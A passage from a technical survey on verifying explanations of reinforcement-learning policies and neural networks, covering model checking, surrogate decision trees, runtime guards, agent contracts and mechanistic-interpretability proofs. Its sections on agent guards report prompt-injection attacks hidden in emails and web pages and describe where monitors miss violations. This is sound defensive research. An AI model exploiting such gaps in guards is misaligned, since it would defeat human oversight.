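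They also suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same language models in settings where no model of the environment exists. They did not test this inference, and their results give some reason to doubt it. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle but 0.59 on job scheduling, where random answers scored 0.53. Without an oracle, it would be hard to tell which of these two tasks a new setting resembled.

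### Checking what the trained policy does

Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, called the policy's induced chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. The robot's induced chain reaches the goal with probability 0.6, no matter how good A would have been.

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented a tool that builds this chain for a trained network:

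1. It runs the network in the starting state to get an action.
2. It adds every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear.
4. It passes the chain to Storm, along with the property to check.

COOL-MC runs the network separately in each state, so it avoids the difficult reasoning about weights described in the last section. This works for any type of network, as long as there are few enough reachable states to list.

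Users write the properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). For example, P≥0.8(F goal) means that the probability of reaching the goal is at least 0.8. The robot does not satisfy this property. P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) means that the probability of reaching the goal without colliding first is at least 0.99.

A blood bank provides a more realistic case. Platelets keep for only about five days, so ordering too many wastes them and ordering too few endangers patients. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a network to choose the orders and then checked its induced chain. The results can grade sentences like these:

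| Sentence | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The risk of running out within 200 steps is below 5%" | 2.9% | true |
| "Stock always falls below five units before it runs out" | 1.5% chance of running out without this warning | false |
| "It never orders 19 units" | expected to do so once in about 400 million steps | false |

The chain has two steps per day, one for the order and one for the demand, so 200 steps are 100 days. An explanation with "200 days" instead would have a translation gap. The expected wait for an order of 19 units is over 500,000 years, so no practical simulation would contradict "never", and the sentence is true for a blood bank's purposes. That figure also depends heavily on the model's assumptions about rare demand.

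The same study shows that optimal behavior can be a misleading guide to a trained policy. The best possible policy has about a 3 in 10 billion chance of running out over the same period. An explainer that described that policy instead of the trained network would understate the network's risk by a factor of about 90 million.

A policy can choose the optimal action in nearly every case and still violate a safety requirement. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models directly write the numerical weights of small networks. In one run, a round of corrections raised a network's agreement with a set of optimal actions to 98.4% but broke a safety requirement about its fuel reserve. The model checker Storm detected the violation, and one more round of edits fixed it. Someone told only about the 98.4% agreement might reasonably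 have assumed that the network was safe.

Model checking can also answer users' questions about a policy. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) turn a question about a sequence of tasks for several agents into a formula in a related logic, then check whether the agents' policy could carry out that sequence. This can correct a user who expects the agents to do something they never would.

### Asking what a decision depends on

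The induced chain records what a policy does, but not which inputs led to each action. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives an example where this matters. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The MDP, based on records of about 17,000 patients, has 717 states and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Patients' probability of survival is 0.633 under the worst possible policy and 0.8751 under the best. The trained network matched the best policy on this measure.

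To find out what the network relied on, Gross cut off one input at a time, rebuilt the chain and recalculated the survival probability. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours mattered most. Another test, which shuffled each input's values, ranked the same input first in 93.4% of states. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose rather than respond to the patient's condition. The explanation "it adjusts treatment to the patient's organ function" is therefore doubtful, even though "it achieves the best survival rate possible in this model" is true.

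These tests measure how sensitive the network is to each input. Cutting off an input can create a combination of values that no patient would have, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the network treats ordinary patients.

The findings can also be added to the chain as state labels. Gross and Spieker (2025) helped develop this approach in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*. COOL-MC labels each state with its most important input, and Storm calculates the probability that a patient reaches a state with a given label. In the sepsis study, the probability of reaching a state where the previous fluid dose was the most important input was 1. That probability is exact, but the labels come from an approximate method.

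A more direct test of the claim about the red tile is to change only the tile's color, to blue, and run the policy again. If the policy still picks B, the claim is probably false. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called FAX that automates such tests. A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. It then tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the policy, and drops or rewrites any that fail.

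They tried FAX on three policies for Crafter, a survival game. One had learned to seek diamonds, another to hoard items and the third to avoid attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game was not enough to explain them. To grade an explanation, another language model derived five predictions from it, each about what the policy would do in an edited state. Running the policy showed which predictions were right.

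Across 41 scenarios, 46% of predictions based on FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best existing method. When the language model reflected on its draft instead of testing it, 18% were correct. Explanations from a language model without these tools led to correct predictions 14% of the time, although they scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency.

The improvement is large, but more than half of the predictions were still wrong. FAX also had an advantage because it filtered claims with the same kind of state edit that the grader used. The 46% is not the share of true sentences, because the tests were derived from each explanation, and a cautious explanation may lead to easier tests. Even so, this method checks the red-tile claim much more directly than any calculation from the MDP, and it doesn't require the game's transition probabilities.

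### Explaining a failure or remembering the game

Researchers often use well-known environments, so a language model may have read many discussions of how policies fail in them and could explain a failure correctly without using the run it was given. Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* with Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a policy fires engines to land a spacecraft. They collected 44 failures and asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain each one, then asked again after removing the name "Lunar Lander" and reversing the order of the numbers that describe the craft.

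When the game was disguised, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while those from DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take this as a sign that the first two models relied partly on memory and that DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the recorded run. But the differences were modest, and the disguise may not have hidden the game completely. It may also have removed information that a careful reader would need, which could lower a model's score even if the model had not relied on memory.

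The grading is also less certain than Storm's, because GPT-5 judged correctness by comparing each explanation, including its own, with one written by a person. One of the researchers reviewed all the judgements and found them mostly reliable.

Qwen3.5's near-perfect score on the river-crossing puzzle could reflect reasoning or memory, because the puzzle is centuries old. Changing the rules so that the familiar solution fails would help distinguish the two. Storm could recalculate every answer exactly, and a model that relied on memory would give the old ones.

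### How large the state space can be

In the published tests, these methods have worked with up to about 1.8 million states. Gross and colleagues used a task in which an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a grid. The agent and both obstacles each have two coordinates, so an 11-by-11 grid has 11⁶ = 1,771,561 arrangements. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, COOL-MC took about 65 minutes to build the induced chain of 52 million transitions, and Storm took about 5 minutes to check it. The check failed on a 12-by-12 grid, which has 2,985,984 states.

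A computer with more memory could handle larger grids, but the number of states grows quickly. A 20-by-20 grid would have 64 million states, and a 100-by-100 grid would have a trillion.

How much smaller the induced chain is than the full MDP depends on the policy. The platelet network reached only 5,209 of the 1,684,220 states in its MDP, because it kept stock levels out of most of the others. The sepsis network reached all 717 states in its MDP but used fewer than a third of the transitions. This reduction doesn't help with Gross and Spieker's questions about optimal behavior, because the best action depends on what every alternative could lead to.

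COOL-MC also requires a finite set of actions and a policy that responds only to the current state. A policy that uses its history can qualify if the state includes the relevant history, but this increases the number of states. A driving policy that works from camera images is far beyond what COOL-MC can handle.

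## Explaining a checkable substitute or guard in place of the policy

The bank's network would be much easier to check if it looked like this:

```python
if amount > balance:
    decision = "refuse"
elif amount > 5000 and months_as_customer < 6:
    decision = "ask for identification"
else:
    decision = "approve"
```

The first test ensures that the program refuses every overdraft, and anyone can explain the rest by reading the code. If somebody trained a program like this to imitate the network, it would be a surrogate, a simple, readable model that stands in for the policy. Another option is to keep using the network and add a guard, ordinary code that checks each decision before it takes effect. One can write a contract for either the surrogate or the guard, but a statement that is true of either may be false of the network.

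### Extracting a tree from a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which turns a policy into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action. Fitting one to recordings of the network isn't enough, because a tree that makes one mistake can reach states the network never visited, where it has no examples to copy. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

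1. It runs the network and records the action chosen in each state.
2. It trains a tree on these records, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. It runs the tree, and records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached.
4. It adds these records to the data and trains a new tree. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The weight in step 2 is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the network's estimate of the total reward from state s, and min Q(s, a) is its estimate if the worst available action is taken there. If every action leads to about the same estimated reward, the weight is close to zero.

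An example from the paper, with numbers filled in, shows why the weights matter. A robot starts in the middle of a long corridor. A 300-point prize lies below the second-to-last room on the left, and a 299.5-point prize is in the last room on the right. The network walks left and turns down at the correct room. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the network in 99 of the 100 states it visits, but misses the turn and scores 0. A surrogate that always goes right agrees in only 1 of 100 states but scores 299.5.

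On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that achieved a perfect score. The same method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

Bastani and colleagues also built a simpler game, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests. Because they knew the game's exact rules, they could combine the rules and the tree in one formula and use an SMT solver to check whether the tree could ever lose. It could, because when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle sometimes moved back and forth and missed. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the revised tree never loses.

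The original network didn't have this fault, although Bastani and colleagues point out that it could have had others. The sentence "it can miss a ball that starts near the edge" was therefore true only of the surrogate. After the repair, the proof that "it never loses" still didn't cover the policy, only the surrogate.

A surrogate can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues have a person supply a "sketch" that limits the program's form, then search for a program of that form that closely imitates a network. The search may find a program that steers a car into a wall. The network would never do this, so its runs contain no example of how to recover. Like VIPER, they solve this by adding situations from the program's runs. According to a survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the resulting programs perform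 satisfactorily but less well than the networks.

### Large trees and small ones

Accurate surrogates are often too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a computer can always list the tests that led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20.

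In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune such trees after extraction, which makes them easier to read. Unless the removed branches were redundant, pruning also changes some of the actions, so a proof about the large tree has to be repeated for the small one.

User studies can miss this problem. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) showed people a surrogate tree and situations from Ms. Pac-Man, then asked which action the tree would output. This tests whether people can read the tree, not whether the tree describes the policy. The researchers chose the tree partly because it outperformed the original policy, so the two must sometimes act differently.

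### What 97% agreement means

The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the policy. A fidelity of 97% sounds high. But if the disagreements are independent, the chance of matching the policy throughout a 100-step episode is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048,

or about 5%. To match 95% of whole episodes, the surrogate could disagree in only about one state in 1,950.

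Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. They might all fall in a few unusual episodes, or every episode might pass through one state where the two disagree. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, discuss a classical bound that needs no such assumption. If m events have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all of them happen satisfies

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

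If the two models agree 97% of the time at each of 100 steps, the share of episodes in which they agree at every step can be anywhere from 0 to 97%. Readers can therefore infer very little about whole episodes from the fidelity score. Developers could run both models and report how many whole episodes match.

### When a proof about the tree covers the network

Suppose a verifier proves that a surrogate never causes a collision in an episode of H steps. Start the surrogate and the network in the same state, with the same random events. They stay together until they first disagree, so the network can cause a collision only in an episode that contains a disagreement. If d is the average disagreement rate in the states the network visits, then

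P(the network causes a collision) ≤ H × d.

With H = 100 and d = 0.03, the limit is 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With one disagreement in 100,000 states, the limit is 0.1%. The limit doesn't assume independence, but d is estimated from sampled runs, so unlike a contract, the result doesn't cover every permitted state.

A claim about the network that covers every input needs a bound on the disagreement between the network and the tree that also covers every input. If the tree never turns the wheel by more than 28 degrees, and the network always stays within 2 degrees of the tree, the network never exceeds 30 degrees. But proving the 2-degree bound requires verifying the network directly, and the 30-degree limit could be verified the same way. Using the tree makes sense mainly if one such bound can support many contracts.

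The simplest solution is to deploy the tree instead of the network. The proof then applies to the system people use, and the tree's text explains its decisions, but the tree may perform worse. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189. However, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree that approximates a policy poorly also performs poorly.

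### Language-model explanations based on a tree

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a surrogate into prose. They fit a decision tree to an agent's recorded behavior. To explain a decision, they extract the tests between the top of the tree and the chosen action, put them into words with a template, and give them to the language model along with a description of the environment.

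One of their tasks is a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some engineers follow a "rescue" strategy and clear rubble as soon as they find it, while others follow a "search" strategy and explore every room first. In some states both strategies lead to the same move, but the tree's tests can reveal the reason for it. If the tests check only whether rooms have been explored, the engineer is probably searching.

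GPT-4 tended to assume the rescue strategy. When it had the tree's tests, its explanations of searching agents in these ambiguous states named the right strategy in 90% of cases. When it had recorded states and actions instead, or no record of behavior, its explanations never named the right strategy. The effect is large, though each figure covers only 20 explanations. The tests helped less with details. Only 25% of the explanations identified the target when a searching agent was heading to a distant one.

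In a study with 29 people, these explanations made the odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move about four times as high as with no explanation. But participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. In interviews, some said they had accepted explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy because those explanations could have been true of a different agent.

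The agents with known correct explanations followed hand-written rules, which let Zhang and colleagues grade the explanations. But such rules are probably easier to copy with a tree than a trained network is. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the explanations reflect how the agent decides. An earlier version, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), says only that the agent "may" have reasoned with the tree's rules.

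A checker could do more with this method than the experiments did. Because the tree can be written out as text, a tool can test each sentence of the explanation against it exactly. For example, it can check whether "It turned east because room 3 was unexplored" is true of the tree. However, a high fidelity score doesn't show that the network used that fact.

### Enforcing a contract around the policy

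With a guard, nobody needs to imitate the network. For the bank, two lines are enough:

```python
decision = network(balance, amount, customer)
if amount > balance:
    decision = "refuse"
```

The contract "if the amount exceeds the balance, the final decision is to refuse" now holds whatever the weights are. A verifier can treat the network's output as an arbitrary value and prove the contract without analyzing the network, so the proof still holds after retraining.

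Reinforcement learning researchers call this shielding. Shielding is harder when danger develops over several steps, because the guard has to act while the policy can still avoid the danger. The usual approach is to find a set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe, and to allow an action only if every possible next state is in that set.

For example, a car moving at 20 meters per second that brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If the guard checks once a second, it must brake whenever an obstacle is less than 60 meters away, because the car would cover another 20 meters before the next check. The proof covers only the guard's calculation, so the guarantee fails on a wet road where the brakes are half as strong and stopping takes 80 meters. It also fails if the sensor doesn't detect the obstacle.

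### Preconditions inferred from a network

A guard could also reject inputs that the network handles badly, if we knew which ones they were. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, try to identify them from the network's weights. Their tool, DeepInfer, starts with a condition on the output, such as a value of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the layers to get a condition on each input. It then compares how often new data break these conditions with a threshold from validation data, and labels each prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

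The calculation resembles the one a verifier does for `withdraw`, but it isn't exact. For a layer that computes 2x + 1 and must produce at least 5, the right precondition is x ≥ 2. The rule printed in the paper divides 5 by the weight and then subtracts the bias, which gives x ≥ 1.5, but an input of 1.5 produces only 4. Separate limits on each input are also approximate, because no pair of limits is equivalent to a condition such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10.

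Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks for tasks such as predicting diabetes and credit risk. They report an average recall of 0.98 for the more accurate models, which means that the tool accepted nearly all the correct predictions. But it accepted most of the wrong ones too. For one diabetes model, it accepted 118 of 119 correct predictions and 33 of 34 wrong ones. A guard that accepted everything would have done about as well. For 24 of the 29 models, the tool accepted more than 80% of the wrong predictions. (The paper's tables also disagree about how many of the diabetes model's predictions the tool accepted, with 151 in one and 108 in another.)

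Ahmed and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.88 between broken preconditions and wrong predictions. The correlation compares totals across models and data sets of very different sizes, so it doesn't show that the preconditions identify individual errors. One diabetes model broke no preconditions but was wrong in 54 of 153 cases.

Even an exact calculation would have the same weakness as other specifications inferred from a network, because it would identify the inputs that produce a high output, whether or not that output is right.

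### Contracts for language-model agents

Guards have become popular for language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as "issue refund" or "send email". These calls have names and arguments, so a contract can refer to them without defining its terms in pixels.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present a guard called ContrAgent. A contract in this system has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent's calls. In one example, the agent needs approval before issuing a refund, and the refund can't exceed $42:

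(¬refund U approval) ∧ G [refund → amount ≤ 42]

Here U means "until", and G again means "at all times". If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, the first half holds but the second fails. ContrAgent detects this without using a language model, blocks the call before it runs, and then reports to the agent which contract was involved and why.

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains. The company's rules allowed some tasks but not others.

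| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker model completed fewer of the permitted tasks (68%), since blocking bad actions doesn't help a model find good ones.

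The contracts were less complete than these results suggest. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that had broken the rules, the same contracts caught 75.1% of them. Correcting the most important input to the checks would have raised this only to 75.4%, so they attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts cover. The explanation "the guard enforces company policy" would therefore be an overstatement.

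Other systems differ mainly in how they reach a verdict. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into a single query to an SMT solver, which also identifies the call that broke the rule. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) combines coded checks with grades from a language model and allows the verdict "indeterminate". Its "pass" depends partly on the grading model's judgement, so it is weaker evidence than a pass from code alone.

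Using a second copy of the same model as the guard is risky because the two copies tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When the agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. If each agent failed on 10% of tasks, that overlap would mean both failed on about 9.5% of tasks, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

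### "Never" and "usually recovers"

Some agent contracts give weaker guarantees. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints, such as a spending limit, from soft ones, such as a professional tone. An agent breaks the contract if it violates a hard constraint even once, but it may violate a soft constraint if it recovers within a set number of steps.

The paper's example uses the same arithmetic as the surrogate that agrees on 97% of states. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 gets through 100 steps without a violation only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If a recovery mechanism fixes 95% of violations, the chance that every violation gets fixed is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The 95% supports the claim "it corrects its tone when it slips", while the stronger claim "its tone is always professional" has only the 37% behind it. The 95%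 also doesn't apply to violations that can't be undone, such as leaking a password.

Bhardwaj reports that in tests over 1,980 sessions, agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. The agents without contracts had no way to detect violations, so this result is stronger evidence that the monitor works than that behavior improved.

### Events outside the guard's reach

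A guard can check only the events it receives. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent that may answer an email only after reading it. If the agent reads the email, leaks a password and then replies, the run still passes a contract that mentions only reading and replying. One remedy is to forbid every action that the contract doesn't explicitly allow.

The same run can also pass or fail depending on how it is logged. Suppose a rule forbids agents from acquiring a file that another agent holds, and an agent lends its file to a helper. The run follows the rule if the log records the release before the helper starts, but breaks it if the log records the release after the helper finishes. Barke and Murali conclude that the method for turning a run into a log needs its own careful definition.

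ContrAgent has similar limits. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1% without any tool for detecting the hidden text. Across all the models tested, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call, and some of these only changed what the agent told the user.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) sets limits on an agent's time and resources, but notes that stopping a model mid-call would require support from its provider. An agent could therefore start a call within its budget and finish over it, which would make the claim "it never exceeds its budget" false.

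### Which sentences the guard makes true

Suppose the bank installs its two-line guard, and an explainer writes these sentences:

| Sentence | What the guard establishes |
|---|---|
| "The system never approves an overdraft" | true, if the balance is up to date and every decision passes through the guard |
| "The network has learned to refuse overdrafts" | nothing |
| "It refused this request because the amount exceeded the balance" | true if the guard changed the decision, otherwise unchecked |
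| "It asked for identification because the request looked suspicious" | nothing |

The first sentence is true because the guard enforces it, even if the network tries to approve every overdraft. The second may sound like the same claim to a customer, but the difference matters to an engineer who is thinking of removing the guard. The third shows that the guard's code explains a decision when the guard overrides the network. If the network had already refused, the guard changed nothing, and the network's reason remains unknown.

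The guard's log can help check the second sentence. If it shows 40 overrides in 10,000 requests, the network approved or queried 40 overdrafts, and the sentence is false. If it shows none, the network refused every overdraft in those requests, but they may have included very few overdrafts.

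## Stating and checking claims about a network's internal computation

Suppose an explainer writes that the bank's network "first works out how far the withdrawal would overdraw the account, and then decides." Testing the network's decisions cannot settle whether this is true, because a network that reached the same decisions in a different way would also pass. A loop invariant could check such a claim about the two sorting methods, because the program had a variable `i` and a fixed place to evaluate the condition. A network has no declared variables. When it processes an input, each node takes a numerical value, called its activation, and nobody decided in advance what any of these values should mean.

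The closest equivalent of an invariant takes four steps:

1. Name a feature, meaning a quantity that the network supposedly computes, such as "amount minus balance".
2. Map it to activations, by specifying which nodes hold it and how to read it from them.
3. State a relation, such as "the network refuses whenever this quantity is positive".
4. Test the relation by intervention. Change the activations so that the feature takes another value, and see whether the output changes as the relation predicts.

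The last step matters because a network can carry information that it doesn't use. A customer's age might be readable from the last hidden layer even if it doesn't affect the decision. But most of the difficulty comes from the second step, which has no counterpart in Java.

### An interchange intervention by hand

Two small networks each add three numbers, a, b and c. An explainer says of each, "It adds a and b, then adds c." As an algorithm, this is s = a + b, followed by output = s + c.

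| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | a + b | c | node 1 + node 2 |
| Network Y | a | b + c | node 1 + node 2 |

The explainer maps s to node 1. An interchange intervention takes the activation that a node has on one input and puts it into the run on another input:

1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). Both networks return 6.
2. Run it on a source input (4, 5, 6) and record node 1, which is 9 in X and 4 in Y.
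3. Run it on the base input again, but with the recorded value in node 1. X returns 9 + 3 = 12, and Y returns 4 + 5 = 9.
4. Do the same to the algorithm. With s = 9 and c = 3, it returns 12.

X agrees with the algorithm and Y doesn't, so the explanation fails for Y under this mapping. No contract on inputs and outputs could have distinguished X from Y.

Causal abstraction is the general form of this test. Write τ for the map from the network's states to the algorithm's states. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention,

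τ(network's state after the intervention) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately. But researchers usually have to sample the pairs, and a score of 100% on a sample doesn't prove exact abstraction, just as passing a test suite doesn't prove that a program is correct.

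Large networks seldom keep a quantity in a single node. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard remedy, distributed alignment search. It converts a layer's activations to new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between two runs, and converts the result back. Training adjusts the conversion so that the network's output matches the algorithm's as often as possible, which means the map is found by searching for one that passes the test.

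### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how to derive a proof from a mechanistic explanation. (Jason Gross is not the Gross of COOL-MC.) They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average.

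Each model has one attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input position contributes to the result. The explanation is "it attends to the largest number and copies it". More exactly, the attention a number gets is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of one, so 60 gets about 41 times as much attention as 57. The head copies what it attends to. A direct path from the last number to the output has almost no effect.

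A compact proof consists of a program and an argument. The program calculates a number b from a model's weights. The argument shows that b never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on one model completes the proof for that model, so the number of operations it performs is a measure of the proof's length.

The simplest program runs the model on every input. It finds the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, and uses no explanation at all. Knowing how the model works allows shortcuts:

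1. Attention mixes the contributions of the four numbers in proportion. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must be right on the mixture. For the input (5, 9, 60, 12), the simpler ones contain the largest number, 60, the last number, 12, and at most one of the others. The program therefore only needs to check inputs with up to three distinct numbers.
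2. Numbers well below the maximum get little attention. The program can treat them as a group and assume the worst of them.
3. The attention scores follow one simple pattern, "larger means more", which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The program can calculate with this pattern and put a limit on everything else.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
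| Up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simple patterns for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. After that, the bounds fall quickly. The last two proofs take less computation to check the attention and direct-path parts, but they save little overall because the copying step still needs a full matrix multiplication. The models are equally accurate in every row. The bounds fall because each proof must use the worst case for anything the program hasn't computed.

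The averaging trick reduces the error that comes from interval bounds treating related values as independent. Suppose one part of the model adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but adding the worst cases of the two parts gives −10. If we know from the explanation that the second part depends mainly on y, the program can add that part's average for each y to the first part before taking the worst case, which gives 0. In the real proofs, the trick doubles the bound.

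Some of the remaining error is hard to reduce this way. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which is roughly a simple pattern plus a small, noise-like remainder. In the trained model, the remainders mostly don't reinforce each other. But a program that avoids the full multiplication can't establish this, so its error limit has to cover the most damaging combination. That limit is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the proved accuracy trivial. Gross and colleagues call these errors "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up. If so, a better account of the algorithm wouldn't tighten the limit, because the noise isn't part of the algorithm.

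A bound of 95.3% on the model's behavior means that it returns the largest number on at least that share of inputs. The bound doesn't directly prove that the model does this by attending to the largest number and copying it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier that receives the weights and an explanation and returns a bound. The explanation serves as a hint, like a loop invariant that a language model generates for KeY. The bound is true even if the hint is bad, though it may be too loose to be useful. A tight bound from a short proof is good evidence for the explanation, because a badly mistaken one would be unlikely to shorten the proof so much while keeping the bound tight. Among the 151 models, those whose attention fitted the simple pattern best also had tighter bounds from proofs of the same length.

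### How far the proofs have scaled

Compact proofs soon helped with a disagreement between two groups that had published different explanations of small networks that learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third explanation that draws on both. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, the program calculates the correct answer's lead over the runner-up in the ideal network, and how far the real network could depart from the ideal. If the lead is 5 and the departure is at most 3, the real network must be right, but if the departure could be 6, the program counts the input as wrong.

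Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on the permutations of five objects. The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% in 0.75 seconds, while trying every input took 2.20 seconds. The bounds were near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. When they inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not work as the explanation described. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks that showed no such departure.

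One of the older explanations never produced a bound above zero, although its proponents had supported it with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true and got similar results, so the interventions had been weak evidence for it. A bound of zero doesn't refute the explanation either, because the error may be in how someone translated it into a program. Similarly, a failed proof in KeY leaves open whether a sentence is true.

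*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines a transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained most of the network but could check its main nonlinear layer only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each of the layer's 512 neurons acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the neurons approximate the area under that curve. This let them bound the layer's error using computation proportional to the layer's size.

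People had to devise each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations of many layers in terms of one set of features. The trouble is again how errors grow. If ε is the error limit on entering a layer, the limit on leaving it is

K × ε + the layer's own error,

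where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 in each layer, the limit goes from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 within four layers. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of one type but not for the whole model. Proofs of this kind are therefore still far from covering a chatbot.

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has since adopted a goal that doesn't require worst-case proofs. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. *Low probability estimation* explains the underlying conjecture that a method using the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. The center would regard even matching random sampling as a major breakthrough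 on one 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny unexplained networks.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

Explanations of a network can conflict and still pass the same test. A programmer who finds a loop invariant doesn't face this problem, because all of a loop's invariants can be true together.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It might compute "A or B, but not both", or it might compute "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to search almost exhaustively, in two ways:

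- They looked for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own, and then for consistent ways to read the nodes as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations.
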